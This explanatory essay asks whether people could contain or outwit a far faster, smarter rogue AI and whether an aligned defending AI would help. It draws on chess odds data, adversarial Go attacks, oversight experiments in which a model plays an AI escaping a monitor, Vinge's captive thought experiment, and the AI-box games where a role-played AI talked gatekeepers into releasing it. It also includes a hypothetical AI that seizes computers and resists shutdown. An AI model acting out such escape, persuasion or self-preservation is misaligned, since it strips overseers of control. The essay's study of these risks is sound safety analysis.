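# Could humans outsmart a far superior and faster AI, and should an aligned AI be used against an unaligned one?

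## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

People who work on AI safety have long argued over how to respond if an AI far more capable than any person turned against the people around it. Two recurring proposals are to outwit that AI and to set a second AI against it.

Suppose a company discovers that an AI it trained has copied itself onto computers elsewhere and is working against everyone who tries to shut it down. The AI writes better software than any of the company's engineers and does a week of their work in an hour. At a meeting about the problem, someone suggests using false information to lure it onto machines that the company can switch off. Someone else suggests asking a rival firm for the use of its AI, which is about as capable and has so far done what the firm asked.

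The trap works only if people can deceive a player that is better at deception than they are. The rival's AI helps only if it is strong enough for the job and keeps to it, and if the rival uses it as promised. The following sections test the argument that the trap is unlikely to work but the rival's AI might help if those conditions are met. OpenAI's founders expressed a version of the second idea in 2015, when they predicted that many AIs would restrain the few bad ones.

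### Superintelligence and its three forms

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field that matters. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass the intellectual activities of any person. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints the passage. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) gave the definition that most later writers adapt: an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Those fields include social skills and wisdom as well as creative work in science. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects, and they do worse than one brain at many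 tasks, such as holding a conversation in real time.

*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), instead describes a superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people. This seems the better test for a contest, because a hostile AI would usually face security agencies, companies and governments, with all their computers, rather than one clever person. A system could beat every individual alive at every task and still lose to ten thousand people who had prepared. Genewein and colleagues also caution that being far beyond human level would not make a system omnipotent.

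The word "intelligence" also poses a difficulty. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on Bostrom's 2014 book, objects that he spends little space on what intelligence is and uses three quite different conceptions of it. The objection matters for any argument about contests, because a hostile system that was better than everyone at mathematics would still need the separate ability to get its way against people who are resisting.

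Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. The simplest is speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind does, only much faster. The blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes Bostrom's illustrations. At 10,000 times human speed, a mind could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day, which is about right, since eight hours times a million is a little over 900 years. He also imagines the 10,000-times mind watching a dropped teacup fall for several hours. A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall a metre, though, which would feel like an hour and a quarter.

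A system's speed advantage is the number of times faster it thinks than a person doing the same work. Physical events do not speed up along with the mind, so the advantage should matter most inside computers and least where somebody has to build or ship something. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on the three forms of superintelligence, reports that, by his figures, electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. These are speeds of components, so they do not translate directly into speed of thought.

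A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds anything that exists now. It does best on work that can be split into parts, and adding members or organising them better improves it. *Superintelligence 5* compares it with greater speed, using the small task of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds the fact ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel finish only a little sooner than one.

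Human institutions are also collectives, although they fall short of superintelligence, and the same guide gives an example of how they respond under pressure. If someone steals chewing gum from a large shop, the shop reacts only as fast as the employee at the door. Any cleverness in the company's response comes from procedures it wrote months or years earlier. A government facing a fast AI would be in much the same position. It would respond well where it had prepared, but otherwise it would be no faster than the official on duty.

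Quality superintelligence is the hardest form to picture. *Quality superintelligence*, Pablo and Leo's entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, defines it as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent. It could carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, much as people do things that no other animal can. Planning against it is difficult because the planners cannot list the moves they would need to block.

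Bostrom's forms of superintelligence differ in what he calls direct reach, the tasks each is immediately good at. He thinks their indirect reach is the same, because any of them could eventually build the others. If he is right, a hostile system that starts with speed alone will not stay limited to speed if it has the time and computers to build the others.

By late 2026 AI systems are ahead of people on some very hard problems, but there is no agreement that they are ahead in general. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The next day the organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof after running several independent checkers, Mint's *Two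 separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. The proof fills some 17 million lines of code, too many for any person to digest, so the machine check is for now as close to confirmation as anyone can offer, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Alpöge wrote that he had steered the research towards a promising approach and that Claude made rapid progress near the end, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. In computer security, Genewein and colleagues cite work by OpenAI in which AI found, validated and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. In *AI is Now Smarter than Me*, a personal account, the programmer geohot (2026) reports that the newest models often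 write a better small block of code than he would. Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who concluded within days of the Riemann proof that superintelligence "is arriving" but still saw gaps in "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* says that there is no agreed technical threshold for superintelligence, and cites the International AI Safety Report 2026, which predates the proof, for the finding that systems still make basic errors in projects with many steps.

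### Aligned, unaligned and rogue AI

An aligned AI reliably tries to do what the people it serves want, within the limits they set. An unaligned AI has aims that differ from theirs, though it need not be malicious. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction based loosely on Bostrom's book, describes a hypothetical system whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as it can in a year. It can calculate a trillion on its own hardware, or about two hundred trillion if it spends a month gaining control of a supercomputer two hundred times faster. If somebody switches it off, it calculates none. A system that pursued this goal competently would therefore have a reason to take other people's computers and to resist its programmers.

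A rogue AI is an unaligned AI acting outside human control. An unaligned system on a sealed computer is not yet rogue, and its builders may not know it is unaligned, because an AI with almost any aim benefits from behaving well until it has more power. A rogue AI can appear even if most builders are careful. In the *FAQ*'s scenario, twenty teams keep their superintelligences locked away and carefully guarded, but a twenty-first is a little less responsible. The other twenty then have to deal with a rogue system, and it starts to look attractive to use a defending AI, which is one that people deploy to protect themselves against a hostile AI.

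This definition of "aligned" leaves open who "the people it serves" are. The *FAQ* gives the case of a superintelligence that does exactly what the chief executive of Google wants. Its builders have solved the technical problem, but one person can now tell it to take over the world. The *FAQ*'s preferred solution is an AI that shares human morality and would refuse such an order from anyone, including its creators. If builders could make such an AI, the public would have much less need to trust them. But the *FAQ* acknowledges that philosophers have argued over human morality for thousands of years without producing anything specific enough to enter into a computer. An AI that shares human morality could also refuse good orders from its builders. An AI that serves particular people is easier to specify, but somebody has to vouch for those people.

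### The six premises

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. A large enough gap in skill and speed decides most contests.
2. Containment, which means keeping a system from affecting the world except through channels that people approve, is such a contest.
3. Once a hostile system is loose, people alone have few good means against it.
4. An AI of comparable power could offset the gap.
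5. Builders can make such an AI aligned and keep it so.
6. Everyone else can trust the builders with it.

The claim about contests starts from the human case. Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) credits humanity's dominant position to its brains, since its muscles and teeth are nothing special. The *FAQ* gives the example of lions, which are bigger, stronger and faster than people but survive at people's discretion. A lone person without tools would still lose to a group of lions, because intelligence needs time and materials before it can decide a contest. The *FAQ* replies that a superintelligence would start out surrounded by human technology and could use it. The first premise therefore depends on the words "large enough" and "most", and the evidence has to show how large an advantage is needed and in which contests. Chess allows a numerical answer because the Elo scale turns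 a difference in playing strength into an expected score, but few other contests can be measured so neatly.

Containment becomes a contest between people and the system, rather than just an engineering job, once anyone wants something from the system. The *FAQ* suggests that a superintelligence locked in a cave with no internet connection is "possibly safe but definitely useless". If people ask it for a cancer cure, they will manufacture a chemical that the system designed and inject it into millions of patients, and their only protection will be their ability to notice if something is wrong with the chemical.

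If the first three premises are true, people have good reason to be careful about which systems they build and release, rather than rely on a clever plan for afterwards. But the premises establish nothing about a defending AI. A person can believe that nobody could outwit a superintelligence and also that a second one would make matters worse. Wang's position shows how separate the two questions are. He finds it hard to imagine people keeping control beside a system a thousand times smarter than they are, as Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'* reports, and he concludes that the industry should change course. He calls it "lazy thinking" to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that only its safety remains to settle. geohot shares some of the fear and would support a pause if one could happen by magic, but he expects a pause in practice to centralise power, and he would rather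 take his chances with nature than with tyrants. His worry about centralised power applies at least as much to a defending AI.

The defender helps only if the last three premises are all true: an AI of comparable power could offset the gap, that AI is aligned, and its builders are trustworthy. The chance of this is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given both. If someone put each of these at 80 per cent, for example, the chance that all three are true would be only about 51 per cent.

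The failures also differ in how much harm they do. If the defending AI is aligned and controlled by trustworthy people but too weak, people are roughly where they were, except that they have lost time and money. If it is strong but unaligned, they may face two hostile systems. If it is strong and aligned but its builders are not trustworthy, the people who control it may be able to dominate everyone else, and may remain able to after the original threat has gone.

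The two halves of the argument are also in tension. If people cannot contain a superintelligence, they could not contain a defending AI of equal power that turned out to be unaligned. Anyone who accepts that premise and still wants such a defender has to get its alignment right without counting on a second try.

People could ease the tension by using less powerful AI. They would hold most of the world's computers at the start, and could run many weaker systems that they understand better instead of one that matches the attacker. It is uncertain whether weaker systems would be enough. Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of today's AI abilities to fall steeply, but they think adversarial situations in particular may require the most capable models. They also expect both attackers and defenders to use far more AI as it gets cheaper.

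## How far greater skill and speed decide a contest

People who claim that humans would lose to a superintelligence are soon asked exactly how it would win. They usually have no good answer, because anyone who could name the winning moves could also prepare for them. In chess, nobody can say in advance how a modern program will beat a grandmaster, yet few people would bet on the grandmaster. The first premise, that a large enough gap in skill and speed decides most contests, also relies on predicting who will win without predicting how.

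### Predicting the winner without the moves

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, explains such predictions with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. Anyone who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted every move. They did know that it would steer towards winning positions, and they could be more confident about the outcome of a game than about the moves leading to it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named this state of mind after the novelist Vernor Vinge, whose editor once told him that nobody could write a story about a mind much cleverer than a human one.

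The entry then adds a second, imaginary program. An observer puts a probability on each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using those same probabilities. The observer expects the same thing from both programs on any one turn, but expects to lose the whole game to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. An odd move from RandomBlue is probably a mistake, while an odd move from Deep Blue probably means that it has found something the observer missed. A defence based on a list of the opponent's likely moves therefore works better against RandomBlue than against Deep Blue.

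To make such a prediction, people need to know what the opponent is aiming at and that it is better than they are at the contest. The contest must also be complicated because, according to Arbital, the reasoning can fail in a very simple, closed setting, where people may already know the best possible play. In Counting-to-21, for example, two players take turns to raise a count by one, two, three or four, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player should say 1 and then answer every move so that the two together add five, which leads to 6, 11, 16 and 21. A child who knows this and moves first will beat any superintelligence. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models write programs to play the game. Above a certain level of general ability, better models did no better at the game, because models at that level had already found the winning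 method.

### What a rating gap predicts

For contests that are harder than counting, the Elo scale gives the prediction a number. A player's expected score against an opponent, with a draw counting as half a win, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the player's rating minus the opponent's. Equal players each expect 50 per cent. A player rated 200 below the opponent expects about 24 per cent, one rated 400 below expects about 9 per cent, and one rated 800 below expects about 1 per cent. From there on, every further 400 divides the weaker player's expected score by roughly ten.

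The grandmaster Andrew Tang played a series of games against an early version of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned chess by playing against itself. He scored 4 points out of a possible 44, according to Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero*. That is 9 per cent, the score that the formula gives for a gap of 400. He drew six games and won one, and Lichess estimated that the program would have avoided its blunder in the game it lost if it had spent a quarter of a second on the move.

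Programs have since moved much further ahead. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a Vietnamese news report from early 2025, put Leela's rating above 3,600 and that of Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, at 2,833. A gap of about 770 gives Carlsen an expected score a little over 1 per cent, which could mean two draws and no wins in a hundred games. The figure is approximate because programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs, and people against people.

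A rating gap also does not predict who would win when one side starts with more resources. In a conflict with a rogue AI, people would start with most of the world's computers, money and weapons.

### How much a head start offsets

Chess has an old way to measure what a head start is worth, called giving odds, in which the stronger player starts the game with a piece missing.

Starting a knight ahead used to be enough for a human to beat a strong chess program. In March 2024 the program Leela gave up a knight and lost 3–7 to the grandmaster David Navara in fast games, VnExpress reports. Another program, Komodo Dragon, had won three games, drawn eight and lost ten over three matches on similar terms, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). The Leela project then trained a network to play from a knight down. It beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman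 in an unofficial match with fourteen wins, two draws and two losses, at fifteen minutes a side plus ten seconds a move. The handicap was still a knight, but the new network was far better at playing from behind. This result should probably worry people who want to know whether their own head start is big enough, because they can test it only against opponents they have already met.

Slower chess helped the human side. In January 2025 Joel Benjamin, a 60-year-old grandmaster rated 2,473, played eight games against the specialised program with an hour on his clock plus thirty seconds a move, and won 4.5–3.5. According to VnExpress, he won the first two games by reaching closed, symmetrical pawn structures, a known weakness of chess programs, and later protected his lead by accepting draws in positions where he was ahead. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs Leela's odds-giving programs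 on his own computers, described a faster match in a forum exchange with Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. Within a day of Benjamin's match, Fabiano Caruana, a much stronger player then ranked second in the world, played nine games at knight odds with three minutes on the clock plus two seconds a move, and lost 8.5–0.5.

At an event in Jerusalem in November 2025, Leela played with a larger handicap, starting without a rook in 31 games against players rated from 1,900 to 2,463. The players again had plenty of time, with ninety minutes plus thirty seconds a move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela won eighteen games, drew eight and lost five. It also gives accuracy scores, which compare each player's moves with those of another strong program. Nobody beat Leela with an accuracy below 97 per cent, and some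 players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. They rarely made obvious blunders. Leela kept the positions complicated until its opponents overlooked something or ran short of time.

From these games, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow chess the program would be an even match for a player rated about 2,600 when it gives up a knight, and for one rated about 2,400 when it gives up a rook. If Leela's rating from a level start is 3,600, a knight offsets roughly 1,000 rating points, though the true figure is lower because Leela was moving at blitz speed. A rook offsets only about 200 more, so the initial handicap seems to matter far more than an increase in it. Hikaru Nakamura, another elite grandmaster, met the same pattern in blitz. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura lost 14–2 when Leela gave up a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it gave up a rook, and that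 he had expected the bigger handicap to make more of a difference. An earlier rule of thumb, in Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), valued each point of material at only about 70 rating points, which would make a knight, at three points of material, worth only 210. The rule may fit comparisons between one large handicap and another, but it cannot explain how Benjamin won.

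In the latest games, from March 2026, Leela gave up its queen for the opponent's knight, a position a strong player would normally resign, and Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over thirty consecutive games. With three minutes a side, the program scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games. Kaufman then allowed one extra second per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that over more than 400 further games against international masters and grandmasters, only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, made a winning score, 20–14. Results from open online play may overstate the program's strength, and *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of ordinary users' games against a related version, warns of a bias in its favour. The Jerusalem games are better evidence, because the players were playing for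 prize money and the organisers ruled out cheating.

So a head start can make up for an enormous gap in skill, but only for people who are very good at the game and make almost no mistakes. In chess, an extra rook does little to help a beginner against a much stronger player. Governments and companies may hold most of the world's resources but lack practice using them against a far superior AI.

### When the stronger side has a blind spot

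A weaker player can also win without a head start if the stronger one has a flaw it does not know about. The best-known example is from Go, where programs have been far better than people for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained a second AI solely to find ways of beating KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker learned to build a position in which KataGo misjudges the safety of a ring-shaped group of its own stones. The paper also reports that one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method and convincingly beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

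KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to the program's training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested how well this repair and two others worked. The retrained program stopped losing to the original attacker, but a newly trained attacker still beat the May 2024 version in 56 per cent of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions before each move. Tseng and colleagues consider KataGo superhuman at 64 positions per move.

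Tseng and colleagues next spent nine rounds training the program against the latest attacker and then training the attacker against the improved program. The final program beat all the earlier attackers, but a new one won 81 per cent of games against it at a moderate level of search, using less than 5 per cent of the computing that had gone into the program. The third repair replaced the program's neural network with a different type, which had the same weakness. Searching more before each move made most attacks less effective but did not remove the problem. They suspect that the cause is training by self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may never learn to handle positions it would not create.

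The KataGo result is good evidence that a system can be far above human level on average and still have faults that an amateur could learn to exploit. It is weaker evidence that people would find such a fault in a hostile AI in time. An AI found KataGo's weakness by playing a long series of games against a frozen copy, whose responses it could query at will. A rogue AI probably wouldn't give its opponents a frozen copy, and it might correct the fault after its first loss. But the result does suggest that people have a better chance of finding such faults if they study a system closely while they still have it in the laboratory.

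### Weaker AI systems overseeing stronger ones

Engels and colleagues built contests that resemble keeping an AI under control more closely than chess and Go do. One language model, the Guard, tries to catch or stop another, called Houdini. In a version of the party game Mafia, villagers look for the one hidden enemy among them. In Debate, a judge listens to two debaters and decides which is right. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer inspects a program in which another model may have hidden a fault. In Wargames, one model plays an AI that wants to escape from a fictional company, a second plays the monitor, and a third decides what happens.

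The team played many Guards against many Houdinis and used the win rates to give each model one Elo rating for guarding and another for evading. It then fitted lines relating those ratings to the models' general ability, measured on a separate Elo scale, and used them to calculate how likely nested oversight is to succeed. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and every step has to succeed. For a total gap of 400 Elo points in general ability, and with the best number of steps, the calculated chance of success was 51.7 per cent in Debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 per cent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent in Wargames. The chances fall further as the overseen systems get stronger.

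Three of these figures are close to the 9 per cent that the Elo formula gives for a gap of 400 points. Some of that is coincidence, because a 400-point gap in general ability does not produce a 400-point gap in skill at a particular game. In Debate, the judges improved with general ability while the debaters' results stayed flat. In Wargames, stronger models were not noticeably better at escaping, so the low figure there probably reflects the game's balance more than the gap in ability. Engels and colleagues also point out that escaping in a game is very different from escaping in reality.

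Perhaps the most useful result is how much the weaker side's chances vary between games. With the same gap in general ability, it has an even chance in one game and about a one in ten chance in the others. People who can choose the contest can therefore do much better than you would expect from the rating gap. They have that choice while they still control the AI system, but mostly lose it once the system escapes their control.

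### What thinking faster is worth

At 10,000 times human speed, a system could do about 27 years of thinking in one day. It would have the equivalent of nearly fourteen months to think during a one-hour emergency meeting, and another nine years if the officials then slept for eight hours.

Those figures show how much time the system has, and chess gives a rough idea of how much thinking time helps. In Jerusalem, Leela performed like a player rated 2,321 at rook odds. In fast games at the same handicap against grandmasters from the world's top fifty, its performance was 2,909. Leela moved at blitz speed in both cases, so most of the difference comes from how much better people play when they have longer. Leela Chess Zero puts the effect of the extra time at about 600 points and gives the usual estimate as around 500. For a game of sixty moves, the slow time limit gives each player two hours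 and the fast one gives five minutes. Twenty-four times as much thinking time therefore adds 500 to 600 points, or around 400 for every tenfold increase. This estimate is rough because it compares two very different groups of players, and many of those in Jerusalem were teenagers whose ratings probably lagged behind their strength.

That rate almost certainly would not hold up to a speed advantage of 10,000, where it would imply a gain of 1,600 points. A person with two years to spend on one game of chess would run out of useful things to think about, and no amount of thought can improve on perfect play. But the figures suggest that even a modest speed advantage of ten or twenty-five times can matter as much as the difference between a strong club player and a grandmaster.

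*Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, an earlier post on Leela's knight-odds games, explains that extra time helps the weaker player, who has the additional piece, much more than it helps the program. So anyone good enough to win at a slow pace has a "fair time control", a faster pace at which the match would be even. Similarly, in the queen-for-knight games, the program performed over a hundred points better before Kaufman allowed the extra second per move, although the players had also gained experience by the time he did. People with a head start are therefore better off in a slow contest, which gives a fast opponent a reason to hurry them.

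Much of the world moves at its own pace, however. Cells divide no sooner because a biologist is clever, and a trial that follows patients for two years takes two years. Factories have to obtain materials and machines, and suppliers, banks and courts take their own time to decide. If p is the share of a project that consists of thinking and s is the speed advantage, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

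Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a task that can't be sped up limits how much sooner the whole task can finish. Suppose nine-tenths of the time on a project goes to thinking and the rest to waiting for experiments, deliveries and approvals. A mind that thinks 10,000 times faster finishes about ten times sooner. If half the time goes to waiting, it finishes only about twice as soon, and even faster thinking makes almost no difference.

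A clever system could reduce the waiting by choosing plans that need fewer experiments or by running several steps at once, but some waiting would remain. Thinking for 27 years without new information is also worth much less than 27 years of research, because a thinker eventually needs to test ideas.

### Whether intelligence brings power

Everything so far assumes that greater intelligence leads to winning, but in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, the researcher Katja Grace (2022) doubts that it reliably does. Elephants are much cleverer than gnats but do not rule them. By her figures, people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, an advantage that falls far short of domination. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major political force. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty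 also bring power, and an AI that people distrust might have none of them.

She also disputes the usual story that humanity rules the planet because individual people are clever. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The American has inherited the discoveries of millions of people and lives in a society that lets strangers cooperate. We should therefore not expect an AI somewhat smarter than a person to outdo a society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Companies already pursue goals that differ from the public's and do things far beyond what any individual could. They cause trouble, but people mostly keep them in check.

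How well this applies depends on the size of the gap. Grace's argument is strong against a single system somewhat more capable than the most capable human, which is the kind she is writing about. She accepts that AI systems with the combined ability of a million present-day civilisations could probably take over. A superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it, more capable than large organisations, lies somewhere between the two. Many copies of one system could share what they learn and divide up work as a society does, and Grace guesses that AI would be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. The comparison with IQ is also weak evidence about such a system, because it looks only at differences between people. Grace replies that those differences are large, citing the gap of about 2,000 Elo points between the best and worst chess players. But this shows only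 that the human range is wide at chess. Since chess champions do not run countries either, the example supports her main point better than it supports the claim that the human range tells us what a superintelligence could do.

Some tasks leave little room for anyone to be much better than people. Grace gives the examples of noughts and crosses, where no machine can beat a competent human, and the fork, which people have already made about as good as it can be. The best chess programs are also near a ceiling. Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* reports that the vast majority of games between programs now end in draws. Yet these programs beat every grandmaster, so a ceiling on skill protects people only where they are already close to it. Grace thinks that competitive tasks usually do leave room, since each side gains from being better than the other however good both become.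 Persuasion, strategy and computer security look like such tasks, although nobody knows how high their ceilings are.

Other tasks are hard because the world is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow until they change the outcome. AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, uses a pinball machine as an example. Each time the ball hits one of the round bumpers, uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. Nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than the size of an atom, and after twelve bounces even an uncertainty that small has grown as large as the bumpers, so being cleverer does not help. A measurement a thousand times better, if it were possible, would add only about four bounces. For the same reason, Grace expects that an AI could not forecast the weather much further ahead than people can, and that its more elaborate schemes involving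 human affairs might fail.

Good pinball players still do well without knowing the ball's whole path, because they watch it and hit it when it comes back. A system that can observe events and react quickly can cope with a good deal of chaos in the same way, and the extra confusion may hurt slower opponents more, as it did the human players in Jerusalem. Chaos is a much bigger obstacle to a long plan that has to work without corrections. A system that must stay hidden would often have to rely on such a plan, because each correction risks exposing it.

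Another, more general reply to the sceptics is that an AI would not need a spectacular advantage. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, a forum essay, argues that being slightly but consistently better at most decisions would be enough to take power away from people over time. This is one writer's opinion, with illustrative numbers from a video game, but the arithmetic behind it is sound for some contests. A player with a 55 per cent chance of winning each round, an edge of only 35 Elo points, has about an 84 per cent chance of winning more than half of 101 independent rounds. Over 1,001 rounds, the chance is above 99.9 per cent. The calculation assumes that no single round is decisive and that the losing side learns nothing and keeps playing on the same terms. Real opponents who notice in time that they are losing change the rules or leave the game.

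Grace's comparison with people who have tools may be the biggest problem for the first premise. An AI artist would have been vastly faster than a person working in 2015 but hardly faster than a person with the art software of late 2022. If people keep getting tools with the same abilities as the AI, the gap between the AI and people with those tools may stay small. Correspondence chess gives this some support, since players are allowed to consult computers and most of their games end in draws, as games between the programs do.

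Grace lists several reasons why a person with a tool might still lag behind an AI that acts for itself. It may be impossible to build an equally able tool without aims of its own. A system that keeps the final goal in view at every stage may make better choices than one that handles each stage separately. People also lose time consulting the tool and thinking about its answers. She expects this delay to matter little in large, one-off tasks such as scientific research, but a good deal when a situation is changing fast. An emergency is that kind of situation. If people respond by letting the tool act without waiting for them, they have done what the second half of the argument recommends and put an AI of their own into the contest, so whether they can trust it matters as much as how capable it is.

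### Where board games mislead

Most of the numbers above come from games, which probably exaggerate how easily a clever system would win a real conflict. Chess has fixed rules, a small board and no hidden information. A program can easily play billions of practice games against itself, each with a clear result. It could not practise taking over a country that way, and a simulation good enough to learn from would need facts about people that the system might not have. The human chess player also plays alone, without the colleagues, institutions and computers that would be available in a real emergency.

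In other ways games understate the danger. Caruana got one move for every move Leela made, but a fast system in the real world could take thousands of steps before anyone replied. Leela also cannot steal a replacement for its missing queen or persuade its opponent to give it one, but a rogue AI could try to gain more computers, money and helpers, and any it gained would shrink people's head start during the contest.

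Games also let the loser try again. Xiong had a losing record against Leela on his first day but won the prize on a later day, according to Leela Chess Zero.

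## Whether people can contain a system smarter than they are

People's head start over a superintelligence would probably help them most in containing it. They build the barriers before switching the system on, control what goes in and out, and can cut the power. The second premise claims that this would still not be enough, mainly because the people containing the system also want to use it.

### The cost of a tight seal

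An AI would be perfectly contained if its computer were in a room that no signal could leave and nobody read the screen, but it would also be useless. Once people act on its advice, their safety depends on whether they can tell good advice from bad.

People can sometimes contain a system smarter than they are, because some answers, such as a proof or the solution to a puzzle, are much easier to check than to find. But most of what people would want from a superintelligence, such as a new drug or an economic policy, has to be tried before anyone can find its faults.

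One compromise is to let the system answer only yes or no. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) attributes this proposal to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Each answer then carries at most one bit of information. Twenty answers can pick out one message from about a million, but a megabyte of software would take eight million answers. This limits how much information the system can pass on, but not the consequences of a single answer. If a health ministry asks whether a vaccine is safe for general use, one wrong answer could harm millions of people.

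Bostrom has suggested building several slightly different question-answering systems and showing people only the answers that all the systems agree on. This protects against a single deceptive system, but not against systems that would all give the same deceptive answer.

### A captive who thinks a million times faster

The engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could confine superhuman machines, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, replied with a thought experiment in which you are locked in your house, with only a limited data link to your masters outside, who think a million times more slowly than you do. Vinge had little doubt that over some years of your own time, you could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. A year of your thinking would take 32 seconds of your masters' time, and a decade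 would take about five minutes.

The captive in this story thinks faster than the masters but is no cleverer. Vinge called such a mind weakly superhuman. He thought a strongly superhuman one would be profoundly different, since a thousand years of life as a dog might never add up to one human insight, however fast the dog's mind ran. The thought experiment is therefore meant to be the easy case for the masters, and if they cannot hold an ordinary mind that runs fast, they should not expect to hold a smarter one.

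The captive does have a problem that Vinge doesn't discuss. It receives news only at its masters' speed. If they take a minute to type a question, the captive waits almost two years for it. It has to work out what kind of people they are from a few exchanges, and it cannot test advice on them without showing it to them. Centuries of thought might not make up for this. On the other hand, today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so a captive of that kind would know a good deal about its masters before the first message.

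Vinge also considered building rules into the system instead of confining it. He expected that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition between people would then favour the dangerous version. Confinement faces the same pressure, because a company that lets its AI answer only yes or no will lose customers to one that lets its AI write software.

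### The AI-box experiments

People who hear about Vinge's captive often reply that they would refuse to let it out. In 2002 Yudkowsky offered to test this by playing the AI while a doubter played the gatekeeper, who alone could release it. They would talk in a private text chat for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper a small sum if the AI was still in its box at the end. He played Nathan Russell in March for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and both let the AI out.

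After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote rules for future games. The person playing the AI may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so it does not count if the AI tricks him into typing the words or gives him a blueprint that would let a real AI escape. The gatekeeper may resist with logic, stubbornness or by dropping out of character, as long as he keeps talking. But he may not consult anyone else, and he has to accept the AI player's account of any test he runs. For example, if he demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say that the AI has given him one.

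Yudkowsky later played three more games for higher stakes, after people began offering him thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the other two and then stopped. His overall record of three wins in five games would fit a true success rate anywhere between about 15 and 95 per cent, even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample. They were not, since his stated policy after the first two games was to play only against people who wanted to use a box to contain a superhuman AI and could not imagine being persuaded to open it.

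The rules also forbid either player from revealing what they said without the other's consent. Yudkowsky's reason was that people who read a transcript would insist that the argument would never have worked on them. That is probably true, but the secrecy means outsiders can't tell how hard the gatekeepers tried, or whether he won with an argument that would persuade a guard in a real laboratory or with one that works only in a game. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

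The gatekeeper who lost the third game later said he had intended to be indifferent to the money. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a strong reason outside the game to win, and he still supported boxing AI systems where it made sense. A guard in a real laboratory would have such a reason, but he might also have real reasons to open the box that no player in a chat room has, such as a sick child or a rival company about to overtake his own.

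The games weaken the claim that a resolute person is immune to persuasion, because Yudkowsky, communicating through text, persuaded at least two people who had said they could not be persuaded. They do not show that a superintelligence would persuade everyone, or even that it would do much better than Yudkowsky did.

### How persuasive AI is now

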